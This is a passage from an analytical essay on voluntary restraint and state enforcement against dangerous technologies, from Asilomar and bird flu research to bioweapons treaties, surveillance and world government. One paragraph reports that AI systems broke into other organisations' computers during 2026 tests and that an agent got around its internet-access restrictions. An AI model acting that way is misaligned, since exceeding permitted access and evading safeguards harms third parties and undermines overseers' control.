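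Other critics think the scientists asked too few questions and invited too few people. During the conference, the group Science for the People circulated a letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own. The political scientist Shobita Parthasarathy made a similar objection fifty years later. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* quotes her as saying the conference encouraged people to treat physical risk as the main concern and scientific experts as the only proper guides. The participants did not foresee the controversies that genetic technology would later cause around the world.

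They also left biological weapons off the agenda. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* explains that many people thought the recent treaty banning such weapons had largely settled the matter. Berg seems to have chosen most of the participants himself. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* calls the absence of Matthew Meselson surprising, since he was a pioneer of molecular biology who had helped persuade the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons. The narrow agenda probably made agreement easier, but it also meant that the guidelines protected people against accidents and did little to prevent deliberate harm.

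### The bird flu papers

By 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread more easily between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human influenza. The first dispute was about publication. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, urged *Science* and *Nature* to leave out important details. NIH, which had helped fund both studies, said the advice was non-binding.

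In January 2012 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind. Fouchier admitted that he and the other organisers were concerned a government might step in to stop the research, according to CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*. As at Asilomar, the scientists restrained themselves partly to keep control of their own field.

The pause lasted a year but did not keep the results out of print. In March 2012 the advisory board changed its mind and voted unanimously to publish all of Kawaoka's paper. Six of its 18 voting members still opposed publishing some of Fouchier's details, but both papers had appeared in full by June. Anyone with the right skills could then read about the methods, while the researchers who had developed them were still observing the pause.

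Forty scientists declared the moratorium over in January 2013. CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reported that the United States had not yet finished its rules for funding the work. Fouchier planned to restart within weeks the part of his research that NIH did not fund. Kawaoka had to wait for American agencies to finish the rules, so his experiments stayed on hold after the voluntary pause ended.

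The molecular biologist Richard Ebright called the decision "premature and irresponsible", because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. Michael Osterholm, a member of the advisory board, trusted Fouchier and Kawaoka to work safely, but worried about terrorists and about less careful laboratories that might copy them. The editors of *Nature* thought the pause had led to closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits and better explanations of safety measures, but they too regretted the lack of an independent assessment.

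The moratorium lasted much longer than its signatories had promised, which is a credit to their discipline. Its weakness was that the same researchers decided both to stop and to start again, so the people with the most to gain from resuming the work largely judged for themselves whether it was too dangerous.

### Editing the genes of future children

In December 2015 the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held an international summit on human gene editing in Washington. The scientists who attended were mainly concerned with the germline, meaning eggs, sperm and early embryos, because children inherit changes made there. The organisers said that it would be irresponsible to use germline editing to start a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad social agreement about the particular use. They did not oppose laboratory research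 on embryos.

The scientists had Asilomar in mind. *Trust in Science* notes that some of those who had called for restraint in the 1970s also took part in the gene-editing debate, and that they presented Asilomar as the start of the same discussion. But unlike the old moratorium, the new statement had no time limit, no single funder could enforce it worldwide, and researchers could persuade themselves that their own projects met its conditions.

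In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by disabling a gene that the virus uses to enter cells. Doctors already had safer ways to stop an infected father from passing on the virus, so the girls bore the risks of the editing for very little medical benefit. Several American scientists had known something of his plans, but none warned the public.

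Chinese guidelines already prohibited He Jiankui's implantation of edited embryos, although they carried no specific criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally, and found that they had forged ethical approval documents. The court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. China later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime.

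The summit's appeal held for less than three years. It probably discouraged many respectable researchers, but one person was enough to break it, and other scientists' condemnation came too late to protect the twins. Prison may deter the next researcher better than the appeal did, at least in China.

### Stopping before anyone can build mirror life

Most of the molecules in living things have a "handedness", like left and right gloves. Proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, while DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can make some mirror-image proteins and short pieces of mirror-image DNA, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Mirror life would be a whole organism, such as a bacterium, built from these reversed molecules.

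In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should build a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems often recognise microbes by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without triggering a proper defence. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not attack it. Some of the scientists had worked towards mirror life, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, who had hoped to make a mirror cell but changed direction after studying the risks.

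The group asked funders not to support attempts to create mirror bacteria, but did not object to research on mirror-image molecules. They thought building a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. Restraint is therefore much easier than it was for fission or bird flu, because nobody has to suppress an existing result and few laboratories have the skills to come close to building one.

In February 2025, fifty years after the original Asilomar conference, about 300 people from six continents met there to discuss biotechnology. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes a much broader gathering than Berg's. *spineless again*, in the campaign newsletter biosafetynow, reports that participants broadly agreed to draw red lines around biological weapons and mirror life.

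Deciding where to draw the line will be harder. A mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the structure that makes proteins in cells, could help chemists produce drugs cheaply, but it would also bring a mirror bacterium closer. Researchers who all oppose the final organism may therefore disagree about the earlier steps. They have given up fairly little so far, and nobody knows whether their restraint would last if a mirror cell became both feasible and profitable.

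### AI companies pause and ask for help

AI companies have much stronger commercial reasons to continue. In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Joliot reasoned similarly in 1939, when he expected to lose the credit and funding for a discovery if his group waited and others did not.

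Anthropic and its rival OpenAI nevertheless paused some work that summer after their systems broke into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI stopped one type of training for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic suspended some riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Each company paused in response to particular failures, and decided for itself when to stop and what counted as safe enough to restart.

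Some employees of AI companies wanted more than this, and in a July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", they asked the American government to back an international effort. On 29 September six large technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's report on the signing, *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Auditors could at least tell the public whether a company was keeping its promises, which nobody could do for the laboratories that observed the 1974 moratorium. By early October the accord was about a week old, so it had no record to judge.

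### What made restraint hold

The table compares the cases. It lists the failed attempt to keep fission secret in 1939 separately from the successful attempt in 1940, because the same people tried nearly the same thing under different conditions.

| Case | Whose agreement mattered | How long it held | Law or money behind it | Breaches and results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Mainly two laboratories | A few weeks | None | Joliot published, and governments took notice |
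| Fission, 1940 | American authors and a few journal editors | Until wartime secrecy took over | No law, but editors controlled publication | Important papers stayed out of print |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Molecular biologists worldwide | About seven months | NIH funding, and binding guidelines afterwards | No known breach of the pause |
| Bird flu, 2012–13 | Forty researchers | One year | NIH funding for much of the work | The papers appeared in full |
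| Germline editing, from 2015 | Anyone able to edit embryos and start a pregnancy | Less than three years | Chinese guidelines with no specific criminal penalty | He Jiankui went to prison |
| Mirror life, from 2024 | A small number of specialist laboratories | Still holding | Mainly appeals to funders | Nobody can build it yet |
| AI training, 2026 | Each company for itself | Weeks, for the summer pauses | A voluntary accord, signed afterwards | Companies set their own terms for restarting |

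Group size does not explain these results, although a small group is usually easier to hold together. Szilard failed even though he needed only two laboratories to cooperate, while Berg succeeded with a whole international field. Berg had the support of the National Academy of Sciences, whereas the French knew of Szilard's plan only through two refugees. Weart suggests that the French might have taken it more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

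The two clearest successes also had gatekeepers. Breit could rely on a few editors to hold back papers, and NIH could withdraw grants from laboratories that ignored its rules. Gatekeepers also reassure researchers who would wait if they knew their rivals were waiting too. They can't restrain researchers who can do without them, as Fouchier could for part of his work.

Asking for only a limited sacrifice also helped. Berg's colleagues gave up certain experiments for several months, and the physicists in Breit's scheme gave up immediate publication but kept the credit. Szilard had even suggested paying young physicists extra if they kept their results secret, since they had not yet made their names. The germline statement offered researchers nothing comparable, and the first person to ignore it could expect to become famous. Rees's doubts about repeating the 1970s moratorium seem justified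 in fields where being first brings such large rewards.

These conditions often occurred together, so six cases cannot show which mattered most. Fear probably mattered too. Physicists in 1940 were afraid of Hitler, and the biologists of 1974 would have been among the first to catch anything dangerous they made.

Few of the researchers wanted to rely on voluntary restraint for long. Szilard asked the government to organise secrecy, Berg's group asked NIH for guidelines, and the scientists worried about mirror life turned to funders. AI employees have gone further by asking for an international effort, because a pause at one company does not bind its competitors. The bird flu researchers were more reluctant to involve governments, and their moratorium did the least to settle the dispute behind it. Voluntary restraint seems to work best when it gains time for somebody with more authority to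 act.

Bostrom's caveat that successful secrecy may leave no public trace applies to these cases too. After the war ended, historians could read Szilard's letters, which is how we know that Turner held back his plutonium paper. Secret violations can also go unrecorded. If a laboratory ran a forbidden experiment in 1974 and never disclosed the results, historians would count it as having kept the moratorium.

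## What state enforcement has achieved, and what it endangers

Joy's best evidence that people can give up a dangerous technology was the US government's decision to stop making biological weapons. President Nixon announced it in November 1969, and said the country would also dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defence, such as vaccines. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, and by 1973 the army had destroyed its stocks.

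The United States gave up less than it seems when it renounced biological weapons, which its generals did not much want. Germs act slowly and can drift back over the troops who release them, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Officials also worried that an American programme would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The case still shows that a powerful state can renounce a weapon on its own.

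### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention turned Nixon's decision into a rule for every country that joined. It opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It forbids members to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, but nobody has the job of checking that they comply. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

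The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its secret weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that also made vaccines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a biologist and leading expert on biological weapons who had urged Nixon to give them up, found that explanation plausible for years but could not settle the matter from abroad. In 1992 he went to the city with a team of researchers, who settled it by finding that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

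Western governments learned the size of the programme mainly from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989. His case supports Joy's idea of combining inspectors with scientists who report breaches, although Pasechnik had to leave his country to report them.

The Soviet programme also weakens Joy's argument for acting alone. He thought the United States became safer because nobody could copy weapons it never developed, but Soviet scientists could develop their own. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, his colleagues did not believe the Americans had stopped. Inspectors at Fort Detrick, the former centre of the American programme, might have persuaded some of them.

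In the 1990s the convention's members began to negotiate a protocol that would have required declarations from relevant sites and allowed visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials said the inspections would expose biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information without catching cheats. Joy had predicted a year earlier that company secrets would cause trouble.

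The complaint that inspectors would miss cheats was partly right, since the same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. But UN inspectors did rather well in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq denied having made biological weapons, but the inspectors discovered that it had imported far more growth medium, the food laboratories grow bacteria on, than its hospitals could have used. In 1995 Iraq admitted to an offensive programme, and the next year inspectors supervised the demolition of a plant Iraq had described as an animal feed factory. The inspectors had unusually wide powers because Iraq had just lost a war.

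States can also go to war on a false suspicion, as they did in Iraq. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded, largely to remove chemical, biological and nuclear programmes they believed Iraq was hiding. UN inspectors had asked for more time. Searches after the invasion found no active programmes. The war and its aftermath killed well over 100,000 people.

### The talks in 2026

Members of the convention did not return seriously to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. According to the United Nations' *The eighth session of the Working Group* (2026), the group's mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures". Progress has been slow. CBW Events reported that, at the end of 2025, members could not hold a substantive annual meeting because they failed to adopt rules of procedure for it.

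The working group met again in August 2026. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, delegates had by then agreed 93.5 per cent of a draft report, either formally or in informal talks. That figure makes agreement look closer than it was, because the group decides by consensus and one country can block the whole report. If the report fails, no member has to stand by the paragraphs it has accepted. On the first day, delegates reopened passages they had already settled informally.

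The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the part on verification. Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions. Countries that export laboratory equipment have argued with importers for decades about refused sales. The exporters want to decide for themselves when to refuse, and the importers want to be able to challenge a refusal.

The draft would create one body to advise on science and another to help countries cooperate. A further working group would discuss verification, so even complete agreement on the draft would not start inspections. The talks have one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a conference of all the members in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". Governments are still discussing verification a quarter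 of a century after the protocol collapsed, which supports Bostrom's claim that international agreement can take too long.

The convention has probably still done some good. CBW Events points out that biological weapons have spread less widely than many people feared, and gives the treaty much of the credit. It is hard to say how much credit the treaty deserves, because the military drawbacks that made Nixon's decision easy would have discouraged other governments too.

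### Inspectors and chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their weapons and certain chemical factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, which sends inspectors to check. By July 2023, when the United States finished, members had destroyed all of the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared, and inspectors had verified the destruction. No voluntary scheme by scientists has achieved anything comparable.

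The inspectors have had much less success with weapons that governments did not declare. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that Syrian government forces had used sarin again in 2017 and had also attacked people with chlorine. After one group of investigators blamed the Syrian government, Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate.

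Russia announced in September 2017 that it had destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons. Less than six months later, somebody used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. A local woman died after her partner found a perfume bottle containing the poison.

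The convention lets any member demand an inspection at short notice almost anywhere in another member's territory, but no member used this power in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may fear that an inspection will find nothing, or that the accused country will demand one in return.

Inspectors can count shells and watch an incinerator, but they are unlikely to find a few grams of nerve agent. Biological weapons are even harder to police, because a small sample can grow into a large stock. An inspectorate like the one for chemical weapons would therefore probably have missed part of the Soviet biological programme. But it would probably have forced the Soviet government to use smaller, better hidden plants, which would still have been better than letting tens of thousands of people work undisturbed.

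States have done better at controlling nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1975. Bostrom counted nine in 2019, and nobody believes that a terrorist group has ever had one. He gives treaties part of the credit. Nielsen calculates that electricity containing as much energy as a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000, but a bomb is hard to make because it needs plutonium or enriched uranium. Governments can track these materials, and no biological ingredient is as scarce.

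### Finding one person in a million

Governments that want to stop individuals have to find them first. If one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty, governments would have to find about 8,000 people worldwide.

If a government had a test that detected every one of these people and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a thousand, it would still flag about eight million innocent people along with the 8,000 dangerous ones. Someone who failed the test would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being dangerous. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, in which even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms because what it tests for is extremely rare.

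If governments locked up everyone who failed the test, they would imprison a thousand innocent people for every real plotter, ten times the ratio Bostrom expects a frightened public to accept. Meeting his ratio would require a test that wrongly flags no more than about one innocent person in 10,000, and governments would still imprison 800,000 innocent people.

Repeating the test helps a great deal if the errors are independent. The table is based on a more realistic test, which detects 90 per cent of dangerous people and still wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. In this example, the government acts only against people whom the test flags every time.

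| Number of checks | Dangerous people caught | Dangerous people missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7,200 | 800 | 8 million |
| Two | 6,480 | 1,520 | 8,000 |
| Three | 5,832 | 2,168 | 8 |

Acting only against people who fail all three checks almost eliminates false alarms, but it misses 2,168 dangerous people, more than a quarter of the total. That would be a good result against burglary, but a disaster if any one of them could release a pathogen that kills billions. The government could instead act against anyone who fails at least one check, which would catch nearly all the dangerous people but flag about 24 million innocent ones.

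In practice the errors would be correlated. A virologist who orders growth medium, reads about smallpox and works alone at night may fail every check for the same innocent reasons. If only one in a hundred of the people wrongly flagged by the first check were like this, 80,000 innocent people would fail all three, outnumbering the dangerous people by about fourteen to one.

Continuous surveillance adds to the problem because the system can make a mistake about each person every day. If it wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, it would wrongly flag about 31 per cent of the population at least once in a year.

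Human reviewers could dismiss many of these alarms. Besides the staffed monitoring stations of his High-tech Panopticon, Bostrom suggests sending each suspicious recording, with identities removed, to 100 randomly chosen citizens. The authorities would see it only if at least ten of the citizens thought it needed investigating. If each citizen wrongly voted to investigate 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the panel would send the authorities only about 3 per cent of the innocent recordings. At 10 per cent, it would send them more than half. The results would therefore depend heavily on how nervous people were, and they would be most nervous just after an attack. Eight million alarms a day would also require 800 million viewings, so everybody in the world would have to watch a recording every ten days on average.

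The harm a false alarm does depends on how the government responds. Locking up eight million innocent people would be monstrous, while sending someone to inspect a kitchen for ten minutes is a nuisance. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests a milder alternative to prison, barring people under only weak suspicion from the equipment and materials they would need to do harm. Most people would never notice that they could not buy a DNA synthesis machine, but the restriction could end a biologist's career.

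One advantage of the Panopticon over a test of character is that it is designed to find people who are actually preparing an attack. A half-built bomb is much better evidence than any personality profile. Inspection works well for bombs, which are easy to recognize, but less well for microbes, because growing a dangerous one can look exactly like growing a harmless one.

The investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five Americans, shows how hard the task can be even with few suspects. The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had worked at the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, and the government later paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. Investigators finally concluded that the culprit was Bruce Ivins, another Fort Detrick scientist, who had helped them analyse the evidence. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and some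 scientists still doubt that he sent the letters. Ivins worked on vaccines and had a security clearance, so if the FBI was right, the killer had passed the kind of check on laboratory staff that Bostrom wants to extend.

### What the American telephone records showed

The best public test of mass surveillance is the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, which began after the attacks of September 2001. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what was said. Analysts could start from a suspicious number and look at its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those. If every number had 75 contacts, these three steps would lead to more than 420,000 numbers.

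Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, revealed the programme in 2013. Officials defended the agency's surveillance by saying it had helped to stop more than 50 terrorist plots. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body within the American government, reported on the telephone records after examining classified evidence. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. It also knew of no case in which they had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or prevent an attack.

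The board found one case in seven years in which the records had arguably helped identify an unknown suspect. He was a taxi driver in San Diego who had sent money to al-Shabaab, a militant group in Somalia, and had not been planning an attack. The board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. Three of its five members concluded that the law did not authorise the programme and recommended ending it, while the other two disagreed. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

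The failure of the telephone records programme is weak evidence about whether Bostrom's Panopticon would catch a bomb-maker. A camera around the neck can show what someone is doing with their hands, which a list of calls cannot. The agency's analysts also needed a suspicious number to start from, so the programme was poor at finding a loner who called nobody. Terrorist plots in the United States were rare, and the police already knew about many of them from informants and ordinary investigations, so the programme had few left to find.

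We can also learn more from the programme about how governments run secret surveillance. It ran for years on a doubtful legal basis, and officials claimed successes that an independent board could not confirm from the files. A much larger system would give officials more to hide and more reason to defend it. But the board did get to see the files, and Congress largely acted on its unwelcome conclusion. Outside supervision worked in this case, though only after someone had broken the law to reveal the programme to the public.

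### A government that nobody can remove

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks a world government could be a worse danger than the ones it is meant to prevent. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited, Caplan asked why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century had ended. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. In the Soviet Union and China, the dictator died and his successors gradually lost faith in the system, partly because they could see that freer countries were richer.

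A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemies, and its subjects would have no freer country to envy or escape to. Better surveillance could help it find dissidents, and medicine might keep its leaders alive much longer. Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that such a government would arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. His estimate was 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25 per cent if only one country remained.

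Caplan himself said these numbers are guesswork, but they make the choice clearer. If someone considers lasting tyranny as bad as the devastation Bostrom describes, then on Caplan's figures a single world government would have to reduce the chance of devastation by about 25 percentage points to be worth having. That person should reject world government if they give the vulnerable world hypothesis a 10 per cent chance, even if it would remove the danger completely, but might accept it if they give the hypothesis a 50 per cent chance.

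Bostrom accepts that a harmful ideology could permanently capture a world government, but the authority he describes could leave most matters to states. The world would then still have many countries, and Caplan's estimate of 25 per cent would be too high. However, an authority that can make any state monitor its citizens, and perhaps keeps its own nuclear weapons, could easily expand its powers.

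The economist Robin Hanson thought Bostrom had said too little about the disadvantages of stronger government. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), Hanson wrote that anyone who looks for unfamiliar advantages of more governance should look equally hard for unfamiliar disadvantages. He has argued elsewhere that a world government might destroy civilization through bad decisions, with no rival left to carry on. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal mistake each year would give it a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that leaders with great powers of surveillance might be more prone to foolish decisions, though he thinks they might also be less prone to them.

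Hanson also doubted that small groups were becoming more dangerous, because he had never seen a data series that showed it. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could 200 or even 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, had also looked for a strong trend in the damage that small groups could do and found none. Kelly's claim is not absurd. In 2015 a co-pilot killed 149 other people by flying an airliner into a mountain in the Alps, but someone who sank a crowded ship in 1815 might have killed as many.

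Bostrom's argument does not depend on a steady trend, because a single discovery could create the danger suddenly, but the lack of a trend is still a reason to think the danger less likely. Hanson also cited the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that rules written for extreme cases tend to work badly in ordinary ones. He suspected that it is very hard to weigh extreme scenarios that call for more government against equally extreme ones that call for less.

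### Governments as killers

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, has argued that Bostrom would give the most power to the actors most likely to misuse it. States have caused many of the deadliest events in history, often killing their own people. A world government would first have to stay in power, and a large minority might hate its constant surveillance. Tabarrok expects the government to crush that minority and look for scapegoats when things go wrong.

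The history of these weapons supports him. The Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons programme, the Syrian government gassed its own citizens, and the United States is the only country that has used nuclear weapons in war. Terrorists have killed far fewer people with such weapons. That might change if the weapons became much easier to make, which is the situation that concerns Bostrom.

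Tabarrok admits that no massacre or famine has reached Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of the world's population. The famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward killed perhaps 30 million people, or about 1 per cent of humanity at the time, but Mao ruled only one country. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of the population in less than four years, and a world government that killed the same share of its population would pass the threshold. The Khmer Rouge fell because Vietnam invaded, whereas under a world government there would be no foreign army to intervene.

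Bostrom considers murderous governments in another footnote. He imagines rulers with robot workers and an AI-run police force, who would no longer need their subjects' labour or fear a revolt. He points out that such rulers would also have less reason to kill, since they could keep power without killing and could cheaply give everyone a good standard of living. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the Khmer Rouge killed many people for being educated or belonging to a minority, even though the country badly needed their work.

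### Building it carefully

One of Bostrom's two general replies to fears of tyranny is that a careful system built in calm may pre-empt a worse one built in panic. Suppose the careful system had a 10 per cent chance of leading to tyranny, and one built in a crisis had a 50 per cent chance. Building the careful system early would then reduce the risk of tyranny only if the chance of such a crisis was above 20 per cent.

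The reply assumes that the careful system would still be in careful hands when the crisis came. A frightened government could remove the safeguards, and it would already have a working network of cameras. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined cameras in every home that the police could switch on only with a warrant. The police might scrupulously obey the law for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and tempting to the next people in power.

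Bostrom's other reply is structured transparency, which divides control among independent bodies and shows officials only the information they legitimately need. Suppose any three of five bodies can authorise a search, and each body has a 10 per cent chance of becoming corrupt. If they become corrupt independently of one another, the chance that at least three are corrupt is under 1 per cent. The division would slow searches only slightly, because if each body were available 90 per cent of the time, at least three would be available 99 per cent of the time.

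But a ruling party that controls the courts usually controls the police and the parliament too, and then five keys are no safer than one. Foreign key-holders would be harder to capture, though few governments would let foreigners decide when their police may search a house. Bostrom acknowledges that people could subvert a well-meant project while building it, that flaws might appear only after a period of normal use, and that other governments might copy the system without its democratic safeguards. The last problem seems the most likely, because a dictator could buy the same cameras and leave out the cryptography.

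### A friendly world, or a vulnerable one

Nielsen traces much of this disagreement to what people believe about future inventions. He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", roughly that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its destruction almost inevitable, even if the world stays as loosely governed as it is now. People who believe this can let science advance freely and ban particular harmful products, such as asbestos and leaded petrol, while those who doubt it may want to limit the research itself.

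Nielsen says he implicitly believed in the friendly world for most of his life and now has doubts. He sensibly treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range, since the world might be safe from homemade bombs but not from homemade viruses. He wants any new system to keep most of the benefits of a liberal society. One idea he sketches is "provably beneficial surveillance". Even a perfect proof of what the software did with the recordings could not guarantee how the police who answered an alarm would behave.

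Nielsen also asks how to make safety profitable, since markets undersupply it. He finds considerable overlap between Bostrom's wish to speed up protective inventions and a manifesto by Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. But he says neither man explains how to make markets favour protective technologies over dangerous ones.

### Spreading the means of defence

Buterin set out an approach he called "d/acc" in his November 2023 manifesto, "My techno-optimism". The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" for several words, chiefly defensive and decentralised. He wanted people to develop technologies that make defence easier than attack and do not put one authority in charge. His examples included cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines, secure software and better ways to check whether information is true. He also thought that places that are easy to defend, such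 as mountainous Switzerland, tend to have freer governments.

Kurzweil had shown a similar faith in defences when he answered Joy. Buterin's version is more attractive than surveillance in one respect, because an air filter protects people from a virus even if nobody has identified who released it, and it gives the police no information about the people it protects.

The approach is most promising against disease. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If cleaner air halved that number and other precautions cut it by a further 40 per cent, each person would infect 0.9 others on average and the epidemic would die out. Neither measure would be enough alone. If infections doubled every three days, detecting the outbreak ten days earlier would also mean about a tenth as many cases when the response began.

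Governments can pursue much the same goal. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) combines disease monitoring and emergency response with laboratory regulation and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A country that can contain an outbreak quickly gives a hostile state less reason to start one. Quick containment would not deter someone who wants to kill at random, but it could reduce the number of people he killed.

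The same defences would fail against a more contagious disease. If each person would normally infect twelve others, as with measles, the defences would reduce this only to 3.6, and the epidemic would keep growing. People would need a vaccine and might not get one in time.

Defensive technology also does much less for some of Bostrom's other vulnerabilities:

- **Homemade nuclear bombs.** Nobody knows how to protect a city from an explosion inside it. Tabarrok has suggested stronger buildings and more scattered settlements, which would save some lives but would mean giving up cities as we know them.
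- **A safe first strike.** A missile shield can make war more likely. Suppose one country has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack would destroy 950 of them. A shield that can stop only 50 is almost useless against the full force, but it could stop everything that survived the attack, so its owner would have more reason to strike first.
- **Slow damage by millions of people.** Cheap clean energy would reduce global warming because people would choose it to save money. If the harmful option stayed cheaper, somebody would still have to tax or forbid it.
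- **Accidents that nobody foresees.** If an experiment ignited the atmosphere, no defence would help.

Tabarrok would address some of these problems by speeding up research. He argues that if every dangerous invention has an antidote, faster progress shortens the time between the two. Doubling the pace of research would cut a ten-year wait to five. That could prevent some disasters, but it would help little if the first attack came within a week, and the dangerous inventions would also arrive sooner.

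Buterin has also proposed measures beyond defence. In a follow-up, "d/acc: one year later", published in January 2025, he considered what to do if superintelligent AI arrived before the defences were ready. He first suggested making the people who use, deploy and develop AI legally liable for the harm it does. In case that was not enough, he proposed a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI computers would contain a chip that needed fresh signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would work for every machine or for none, so the bodies could not exempt a favoured company or country.

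This divides control much as structured transparency does, but applies to industrial computers instead of people's homes. It would still be coercive, because governments would have to make chip manufacturers include the device and stop anyone from selling computers without it. A country that refused could keep its machines running while other countries' machines stood idle.
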